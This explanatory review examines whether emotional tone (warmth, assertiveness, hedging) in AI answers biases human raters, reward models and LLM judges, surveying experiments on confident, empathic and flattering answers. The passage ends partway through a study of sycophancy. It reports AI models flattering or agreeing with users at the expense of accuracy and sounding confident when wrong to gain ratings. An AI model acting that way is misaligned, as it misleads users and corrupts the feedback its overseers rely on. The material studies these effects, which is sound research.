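# Whether emotional tone in AI answers biases reward models and human raters

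## What tone is, who rates it and when a preference for it is a bias

Emotional tone is the feeling that an answer's wording expresses, such as cheerfulness, warmth, sadness, anger or fear. It is distinct from what the answer claims, so a chatbot can give the same bus timetable in a friendly or a flat voice. Tone matters to AI developers because they train and rank language models (the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT) partly on ratings of their answers. If raters give extra credit to answers that sound caring or certain, training on those ratings can push a model towards sounding that way, whether or not its answers improve.

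### The raters and the path into training

A human rater is a person who scores or compares model answers. Raters include paid labelers who follow a developer's written guidelines, participants in studies, and ordinary users who vote. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced researchers to Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user puts one question to two anonymous models and votes for the answer they prefer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

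The usual record of such a comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but that developers then usually keep only which answer won. He adds that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, because it only has to be better than the other answer and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason, so a choice made for accuracy looks the same in the data as one made for kindness.

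Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its last stage altered so that it outputs one number instead of text. The standard way to connect scores with preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has the score r_B, then

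P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a correct answer scores 2.0 and a wrong one 1.5. The difference is 0.5, so the correct answer has a 62% chance of being preferred. The chance would be 50% if the scores were equal and 95% if the correct answer led by three points. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference matters. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

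This procedure does not tie the score to truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the score as reflecting whatever aspects of an answer the raters used, and the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. If the raters judged answers partly by tone, the score partly reflects tone.

The last step is preference training, which makes a model produce answers that raters or a reward model prefer. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits the change. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an exact formula for the model to which this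 process would converge. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the pairs without a separate reward model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, point out that these methods capture equivalent preferences from the data, so a model trained without a reward model still learns the raters' tastes.

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. Zheng and colleagues describe three forms, in which the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades an answer using a reference solution. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, add yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Unlike a standard reward model, a judge works from written instructions, which can list biases to avoid. In their comparison prompt, Zheng and colleagues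 tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favor an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. They don't mention tone. Developers also use judges' verdicts to build preference pairs, so a judge's tendencies can affect training.

### Three dimensions of tone

Everyday words such as "positive" or "reassuring" run together three things that a rater may respond to separately.

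The simplest kind of tone is positive or negative emotion. Machine-learning papers often call it sentiment, but changing the sentiment can also change the content. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for finding out what reward models respond to, gives the example of a film review in which "worst movie" becomes "best movie". That edit reverses the reviewer's verdict, which a change of tone in the sense used here would not do.

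Warmth is wording that conveys friendliness, care or empathy towards the user. Warm wording can also be sad, as in condolences. Psychologists treat warmth and competence as the two basic dimensions on which people judge others, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) applies both to chatbots. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) measures warmth by comparing how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said".

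Assertiveness is how certain an answer sounds, whether or not it is right. Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) sorts phrases into strengtheners, such as "very confidently", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure". Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, use three levels: hedged ("might", "perhaps", "seems"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") and confident ("definitely", "obvious", "without doubt"). Assertiveness is not strictly an emotion, but a rater can respond to it separately from the claim, as with warmth. It is also separate from fear, since a frightened person can still sound certain.

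Suppose a parent asks how soon chickenpox would show after contact with a sick child. The same fact can appear in all of these versions:

| Tone | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Chickenpox symptoms appear 10 to 21 days after exposure. |
| Warm | It's good that you're looking out for your child. Chickenpox symptoms appear 10 to 21 days after exposure. |
| Fearful | Oh no, what a frightening wait. Chickenpox symptoms appear 10 to 21 days after exposure. |
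| Confident | Without doubt, chickenpox symptoms appear 10 to 21 days after exposure. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but chickenpox symptoms appear 10 to 21 days after exposure. |

The hedged version comes closest to changing the content, because "I'm not sure" is a claim about how far to rely on the answer. This makes it harder to tell whether raters who dislike hedges are biased.

### Sycophancy, length and formatting

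Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, so it involves content as well as tone. Ibrahim and colleagues use the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. Correcting the mistake kindly would be warm but not sycophantic, while a curt "Yes, London" would be sycophantic. Their experiments separated warmth from sycophancy by rewriting answers to be warmer with the same content and testing for sycophancy by adding false beliefs to the questions. The two overlap in praise, since "What a brilliant plan" is both friendly wording and an assessment of the plan.

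Length causes more practical trouble because the warm and fearful answers about chickenpox are longer than the plain one, so a rater who simply likes long answers would appear to like emotional ones. Zheng and colleagues use the term "verbosity bias" for a judge's tendency to favor longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate. Experimenters studying warmth have to match lengths or correct for them afterwards. The cold style that Ibrahim and colleagues used for comparison has the same problem, since it was direct and concise as well as emotionally neutral. Lambert separates style from formatting, which is the visible structure of an answer, such as headings, lists and bold type. Emojis are hard to assign to either category because they decorate a page and also express a feeling.

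### Tone bias and the test for it

Tone bias is a change in rating that tone causes when content and correctness stay fixed and tone is not what the rater should be rating. The causal part of this definition has a standard mathematical form. For a reward model R, a prompt X and an attribute such as warmth, Reber and colleagues define the effect as

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where Y(1) is an answer with the attribute, Y(0) is the same answer without it, and E is the average over many prompts. The difficulty lies in "the same answer". Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite one version into the other, and the rewriter may also correct typos or tidy the grammar. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls the ideal rewrite intractable and settles for approximations. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite twice. They turn a cold answer warm, turn the warm version cold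 again, and compare the two rewrites, so that both carry the rewriter's habits. The correction works if those side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute.

An average effect still does not show whether tone can outweigh correctness. The ideal test for that gives each question a correct answer and a wrong one, each written in every tone. For the chickenpox question, the wrong answer might be "2 to 5 days". Comparing the plain correct answer with the warm correct answer isolates the effect of tone. Comparing the hedged correct answer with the confident wrong one tests whether tone can outweigh correctness. In the numerical example above, the correct answer scored 2.0 and the wrong one 1.5. If confident wording added 0.8 to the wrong answer's score, the correct answer would win only 43% of the time.

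*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* comes close to this design. Each pair has a correct answer and a wrong one, and each answer can have a strengthener, a weakener or neither, which makes nine combinations. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because some judges favor whichever answer comes first. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a similar three-by-three grid for reward models, varying length and formatting instead of tone. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses that benchmark. In a study with human participants, Park and colleagues randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording, independently of whether they had planted an error in the reasoning.

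Tests on LLM judges also need to account for verdicts that change even when the prompt does not. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives the identical prompt again. The robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the wording of an answer changes. A robustness rate of 85% suggests that wording affects the verdicts if the consistency rate is 99%, but tells us very little if the consistency rate is 86%. Neither rate shows whether the changes favour warm answers. A judge whose verdicts flip equally often for and against warm answers is unstable but has no overall bias towards warmth.

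### When a preference for tone is legitimate

The other half of the definition, that the rater should not be rating tone, depends on the purpose of the rating. If a user writes that her father died last week and asks how to close his bank account, a reply that offers condolences and then gives the steps is better than the steps alone, and a rater who prefers it has made no mistake. Lambert gives a milder example, in which a user panicking about a presentation the next day gets one blunt reply and one supportive reply. Most people in that state would probably want the supportive one. But the blunt reply recommends several practice runs, while the supportive one recommends a single run and then rest, so a vote for the supportive reply might be a vote for its advice. Ordinary preference pairs often have this problem, because two separately written answers rarely differ in tone alone.

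Hedges deserve credit when they match a real chance of error. If a model gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time, "I'm not sure" is useful information and "without doubt" is misleading. The case is different for easy questions, such as finding the first prime number above 50, an item in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* The correct answer, 53, comes with "I'm not sure", and the wrong answer, 51, comes with "a high degree of certainty". A rater asked to pick the correct answer should pick 53, and choosing 51 because it sounds sure is an error. If asked to grade 53 for overall quality, though, the rater could fairly take something off for needless doubt about simple arithmetic.

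A good rater of overall quality can take tone into account. On a factual question with a clear answer, such a rater would rank the confident correct answer first, followed by the hesitant correct answer, the hesitant wrong answer and the confident wrong answer. Tone affects the order among correct answers and among wrong ones, but it never lifts a wrong answer above a correct one.

It is harder to classify a rater's preference for the friendlier of two correct answers to a neutral question. Lambert defends style as a real part of an answer's value, and the preference is legitimate if the developer wants to know what users enjoy. It is a bias if the developer wants to know which model is more accurate. Developers can use the same label for both purposes, so a preference for warmth that is reasonable in a conversation about grief can become part of a single score that they also use to grade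 answers about drug doses.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments that randomly assign tone to answers can show that tone changed people's ratings. But their participants are often not the paid labelers who produce training data, and rating trust in an answer is a different task from choosing between two answers. Persuasion research covers confident and emotional human speakers and mostly measures changes in belief, so it can suggest why tone might influence raters but does not measure how much tone changes ratings of AI answers. Reward models and LLM judges are easier to test because researchers can run the full crossed design on thousands of answers. The results hold for the models tested but may not carry over to later models, let alone to people.

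Public votes and preference datasets record choices that people made in actual use, but tone in them varies along with other features of the answers. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the negative texts also have more typos, so a reward model that penalizes typos but not negative sentiment would appear to penalize both. Theory can predict what training would do with a bias of a given size, but researchers have to measure that size. Training results bear most directly on the practical question because they show how a finished model behaves. To attribute that behavior to the raters' response to tone, researchers need a second training run that differs only in the ratings.

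## Experiments in which people rate confident and hesitant answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that human raters overlook more mistakes when an answer sounds confident. The raters were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

The researchers first examined what an overall rating captures. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also struggled to judge facts separately from everything else. When shown an answer to a different prompt, they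 correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors, even though the mismatch had not made the text any less true.

### Hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive

For the main experiment, the researchers added instructions, hidden from the raters, to the prompts. In one version, they told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the topic. In another, they told it to respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively. Two more versions varied complexity by asking for simple language suited to a child or for an expert's technical terms, and a baseline version had no added instruction. Five models wrote 1,500 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations. Separate groups scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex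 each answer was.

A model may also make more mistakes when it answers in an authoritative tone, so the researchers needed to estimate the true error rates. They checked a subset of 300 answers themselves and used their marks as the expert standard. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
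|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, whereas the crowdworkers found them in less than a third as many. The crowdworkers missed these errors even though their guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also missed more cases in which an assertive answer misrepresented the user's own material. Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported similar factual error rates for simple and technical answers (5.1% and 4.4%), so they were not just deferring to anything that sounded educated.

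The expert standard is the weakest part of this design. The researchers knew their own hypothesis and could presumably tell assertive answers from cautious ones as they read. Their sample was also small. If they divided the 300 checks evenly among the five versions, they found about 14 faulty answers among 57 assertive ones and 6 among 48 cautious ones, a difference that chance could produce. But the crowdworkers could have been equally good at spotting errors in both only if the cautious answers contained about three times as many errors as the assertive ones, and the researchers found more errors in the assertive answers.

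The instructions also changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. An error in a long, detailed guide may be harder to find than one in a short, vague answer. The experiment shows that raters miss more errors in answers written to sound assertive, but it doesn't establish that the wording was the cause. It also didn't compare a wrong assertive answer with a correct cautious one.

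### Assertiveness and rated quality

Across the answers, rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 with rated assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may sound assertive because there was something definite to report. The task's wording adds to the doubt because raters scored assertiveness by answering a question, labelled "Persuasiveness", about how assertive and persuasive the answer was, and a good answer is likely to be persuasive whatever its tone.

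The hidden instructions give better causal evidence than the correlation does, and they suggest a smaller effect. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality than the baseline, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. This suggests that a cautious tone lowers scores more than an assertive tone raises them, though some of the drop must come from the refusals, which raters penalize heavily.

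Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human ratings had made models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, with Command 52B, a commercial model from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF. Among answers that raters considered equally good, Llama 2's sounded more assertive than Command's. The researchers call this result preliminary, and it is weak evidence about training because the two models also differed in size, maker and data. The comparison does show that a model can earn good ratings without sounding especially sure.

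One of their smaller findings suggests a partial remedy. Some raters had to check an answer for specific errors before scoring it overall, and in almost every case their scores followed the errors more closely than those of raters who gave only an overall score. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, build on the same experiment but propose matching two answers for assertiveness before asking a labeler to choose between them.

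### How much assertive wording reveals

Trusting assertive answers would be reasonable if models sounded sure only when they had good grounds. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with LIAR, a collection of 12,800 political statements assessed by professional fact-checkers. GPT-4 judged whether each statement was true, explained its verdict and scored its own certainty. The researchers adjusted these scores to match how often the model was right. To measure how assertive the explanations were, they trained another model on 800 texts that people had rated for assertiveness. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3. Certainty scores varied widely while assertiveness scores stayed near the middle of the scale, so a reader could learn little about the model's certainty from the wording of its explanations.

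That figure may be somewhat too low. An appendix describes certainty as the predicted probability that a statement is true. If the correlation used that score unchanged, a firm and justified verdict of "false" would have counted as low certainty.

The researchers also asked 467 Americans to rate the assertiveness of GPT-written explanations from 0 to 10. The ratings had a correlation of just 0.15 with the model's certainty, partly because the researchers had deliberately produced more and less assertive versions of each explanation. Participants rated only assertiveness, so the survey shows that people notice assertive wording but not that they reward it.

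How confidently an answer is worded carries some information about whether it is right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models available in 2023 multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts that invited them to express certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that hedged and 25% for random guessing. A rater who preferred the confident answers would have done better than chance, but nearly half of those answers were wrong.

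Findings are mixed on whether models report higher numerical confidence when their answers are right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with its accuracy, though with a bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. For one cluster of wrong answers, models reported almost no confidence in the answer when it came from the user, but up to 60% when it appeared as their own.

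### Trust when the answer's truth is hard to judge

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

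The researchers then asked the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at each of three answer lengths. Each step up in stated certainty raised participants' trust, for every model and question type. Longer explanations also raised trust, but did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. A model told to sound unsure often invented reasons for doubt, so the answers differed in content as well as stated certainty. For example, in a correct answer about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. However, the shortest version contained only the answer and a statement of certainty.

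These comparisons average over right and wrong answers, so they do not show whether people trusted a confident wrong answer more than a hesitant right one. If wording strongly affected trust and correctness barely did, this was presumably common. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates became more accurate. This suggests that participants responded sensibly to hedges, but that models did not usually hedge in the right places.

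Zhou and colleagues came closer to finding a reversal, in a game about obscure capital cities. They showed 25 participants a question and only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's". Participants could rely on Marvin or choose to look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty and about 10% when it expressed doubt. They also relied on it about 90% of the time after a plain opening such as "The answer is", so they treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

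In later versions, participants saw Marvin's whole answer and played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. In the first 20 rounds, one group of 25 saw five wrong answers that Marvin worded confidently, and relied on them 73% of the time. In the first version, participants relied on answers with hedged openings only 10% of the time. Confident wording therefore outweighed correctness in the sense that people relied on false answers and looked up hedged ones that could have been true. But the two figures come from different groups, and looking up an answer doesn't mean rating it badly. Checking a hesitant answer is sensible for someone who doesn't know the right one and loses a point for a mistake.

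Misplaced confidence also affected participants for longer than misplaced doubt. After the first 20 rounds, Marvin's wording became reliable for everyone. Participants who had been given confident wrong answers then averaged 86% accuracy, up from 76%, while those who had been given hesitant right answers improved from 66% to 98%.

### Trust when people can check

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging when people could also consult other sources, as they often can. In the experiment, 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory, using any resource they liked. Some saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge,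 either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random and left the rest of the text unchanged, so this experiment isolates the effect of wording much better than the hidden instructions did.

The table shows how often a participant's final answer matched the AI's. The last column shows how often people who never saw the AI reached the same answer. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy rates Kim and colleagues report, since each question had only two possible answers.

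| The AI's answer | Group with "I'm not sure, but" | Group with "It's not clear, but" | No AI shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 92.9% | 94.8% | 77.9% |
| Right, hedged | 89.2% | 83.1% | 77.9% |
| Wrong, plain | 56.4% | 67.2% | 35.3% |
| Wrong, hedged | 48.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% |

Participants agreed with hedged right answers much more often than with plain wrong ones, so tone did not outweigh correctness here. Hedging also reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. However, without any AI (last column), 78% of people already reached the right answer on the questions that the AI got right, and nearly all of them had searched the internet. Compared with having no AI, a right answer with a first-person hedge raised agreement by 11 percentage points, while a plain wrong answer raised it by 21. Right answers had less room to gain, so the two increases are not strictly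 comparable. But they suggest that participants favored right answers partly because they could find them elsewhere, which a rater who works quickly from the text alone may not do.

The same experiment shows why raters might mark down useful hedges. Participants who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who saw only plain answers. But they were less willing to use the system in future (2.9 versus 3.3 on a five-point scale), and one called the AI "very non-committal". Training a model on those willingness ratings would have discouraged the wording that made participants more accurate. General hedges did not lower willingness, but their benefit to accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant.

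### Hedged answers in preference data

Trust experiments do not produce preference pairs, so Zhou and colleagues also searched four existing preference datasets for hedges and expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The data thus show a small penalty for hedging and no advantage for expressing certainty, which fits the pattern in Hosking and colleagues' quality scores.

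Zhou and colleagues conclude that human annotators are biased against uncertainty, but their counts cannot establish that because they did not control for correctness. Their own tests showed that models' hedged answers are wrong more often, so raters who cared only about accuracy would also reject more hedged texts. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, as its name indicates, so its labels may not record human choices. Even so, a reward model trained on these datasets could learn to associate hedges with rejection.

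### Newer models and more knowledgeable raters

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and English-speaking members of the public. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the error rates are out of date, but there is no obvious reason why people would now react differently to the words "I'm not sure". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the finding of excessive reliance beyond English.

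Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the effect of expressing uncertainty depends on where and how a system does it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of placing hedges in an AI partner's messages. When the researchers hedged only messages they knew were wrong, people's acceptance of correct messages hardly changed, from 79% to 74%. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the placement, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct messages. Acceptance dropped by 18 points for correct messages and by 16 points for the errors that the AI had flagged. Neither drop was statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that badly placed hedges reduce acceptance of right answers as much as wrong ones.

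*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays that mark uncertainty in an answer, rather than hedged wording. People agreed with the AI more often when the display marked uncertainty for individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's text. Such detailed marking may make an answer look more trustworthy, whereas "I'm not sure" had the opposite effect in the medical experiment.

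It is less clear whether expertise protects raters. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated annotators might reduce the bias, but they did not test this. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% with those who rated it below 50%. With GPT-3.5, the higher-rated group ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60% of the time and the other group 58%, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. But self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for real expertise, and a doctor checking a medical answer may be much harder to mislead than a confident amateur.

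## Experiments in which people rate warm, empathic and flattering answers

People may rate an AI answer highly because it sounds empathic, because it agrees with them, or because its warmth leads them to overlook a mistake. Only the third is tone bias in the strict sense, because empathy may be what the researchers asked people to rate, and agreement changes what an answer claims as well as how it sounds. Thousands of participants have rated empathic and agreeable answers, but their ratings provide much less evidence on whether warmth leads people to overlook mistakes.

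### Empathy ratings of chatbots, doctors and crisis workers

In an early study, Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared doctors' replies to 195 patient questions on a public forum with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Clinicians rated both without knowing who had written them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that the clinicians considered 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of evaluations. They also rated the quality of the information, but with a general score that does not count errors.

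Later studies mostly agree. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies that used real patients' questions or messages. AI received significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 of them, while two dermatology studies favored the human professionals. The researchers could pool data from 13 of the 15 studies, and found an average advantage for AI of 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale. The pooled figure does not show whether the more empathic answers were also more accurate. The studies are also fairly weak. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six and moderate in nine, and all but one used an unvalidated empathy measure.

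*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used a format much closer to a preference pair. Like paid labelers, its 556 participants judged replies to somebody else. They read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4. They rated the compassion of each reply from 1 to 5 and then chose the one that better addressed the experience.

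In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five laypeople whom the researchers chose from a group of ten for their compassionate writing. The AI replies still scored higher, at 4.08 against 3.50 in the first experiment (d = 0.73, the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between participants). The last two experiments used replies by five volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline and had similar results, with the AI scoring 4.08 against 3.47 in the third. In all four experiments, the AI's advantage was larger for accounts of bad experiences. The helpline volunteers had trained to support callers by telephone, so their written replies may not have reflected their full skill. The accounts called for sympathy rather than information, and the researchers did not measure accuracy.

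### Replies labelled as AI

Telling participants which reply came from AI roughly halved its advantage. In the experiment with crisis workers, the compassion gap was 0.83 points when participants did not know the source and 0.38 when they did. They chose the AI reply 74% of the time without knowing the source and 62% when they knew it. For the selected laypeople, the figure fell from 68% to 57%.

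Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of the stated author from the effect of the text. They used 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions, with both replies to each. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one reply, and imagined being the patient. They told some participants who had really written the reply and misled the others. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

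| Actual author | Author named to participants | Empathy | Quality of information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Labeling a reply as a chatbot's lowered every rating, whoever had written it. The text mattered more than the label, since chatbot replies labeled as a chatbot's still scored well above physicians' replies labeled as a physician's. The size of the label's effect is a little uncertain because the researchers excluded participants who misremembered which author they had been told. The final sample contained 978 people who had been told the author was a physician and only 476 who had been told it was a chatbot.

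The label probably matters less when developers collect ratings for training. Both answers in a typical preference pair come from AI, and raters know this. If raters mark both answers down equally for being AI-written, their preference does not change.

### Why high empathy ratings do not isolate tone

The replies in these comparisons differed in more than warmth. Ruben and colleagues had trained coders score the replies from 1 to 3 on 13 features, and the coders did not know that any replies came from AI. The chatbot's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings than the physicians' replies (1.81 against 1.19), but also more biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51) and more step-by-step structure. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed (1.11 for the chatbot against 2.42 for physicians). A patient who prefers the chatbot's unhurried reply may be responding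 to its thoroughness.

One question came from a 28-year-old who might have an undiagnosed narrowing of the aorta and had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. The physician expressed sympathy and explained that the figure applied to people who never get treatment. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and its treatment, and wrote that the outlook depends on many factors. ChatGPT's reply has more reassuring phrases, but the physician's addresses the frightening figure more directly. An overall rating would combine these differences in tone and content.

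Length is another likely cause. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that ChatGPT's answers in the study by Ayers and colleagues were significantly longer than the physicians'. In a study by Soroudi and colleagues (2024), which Howcroft and colleagues include in their review, medical students rated full and brief ChatGPT answers. The full answers scored higher for empathy than those of plastic surgeons and other providers. The brief answers' empathy scores did not differ significantly from the providers', although the study could have missed a small difference.

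Users who perceive more empathy in an AI assistant tend to be more satisfied with it. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analyzed 672 conversations in which people used an AI assistant for tasks such as writing, learning a skill or coping with distress. Perceived empathy had a correlation of 0.64 with satisfaction. Empathy may have made users more satisfied, or users who got useful help may have described the assistant more kindly. Before the conversations, users said they wanted much more empathy for personal problems than for work assignments or learning. A rater who rewards warmth in a conversation about distress may therefore be rewarding what the user wanted.

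### Varying the dose of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the behavior of a single model instead of comparing human and machine writers. They trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that can be added to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. Adding the vector made Llama 3.1 70B more "relationship-seeking", and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The multiplier λ set the strength, from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. In a preliminary study with 297 people, higher values of λ steadily increased relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence.

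Relationship-seeking includes warmth, but the steered model also joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and disclosed things about itself. In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five steering strengths. The participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy, and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

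On average, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but not noticeably more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3). The effect of warmth on a rating can therefore depend on the question raters answer. Developers who ask which answer people like may reward warmth that they would not reward if they asked which answer is more helpful.

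That conclusion needs some caution because each participant used only one version. People comparing two answers side by side would notice a difference in warmth more easily, and this might also affect how helpful they judged each answer to be. A helpfulness rating also doesn't show whether the participant would have caught a mistake.

Ratings of engagement and likeability peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking and fell at the most intense level. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their steered model at λ = 0.28, which is somewhat on the warm side of the scale.

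The advantage also shrank with time. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had come to like the warm versions a little less and the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used for training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behavior in the long run. Raters who compare two answers within a few minutes are more like the participants on the first day than in the fourth week.

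Relationship-seeking versions added an average of 6 points to participants' reported sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. People could therefore become more attached to a model while finding it less engaging.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a kind of flattery in which a model tells users that they behaved well. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving a relative out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

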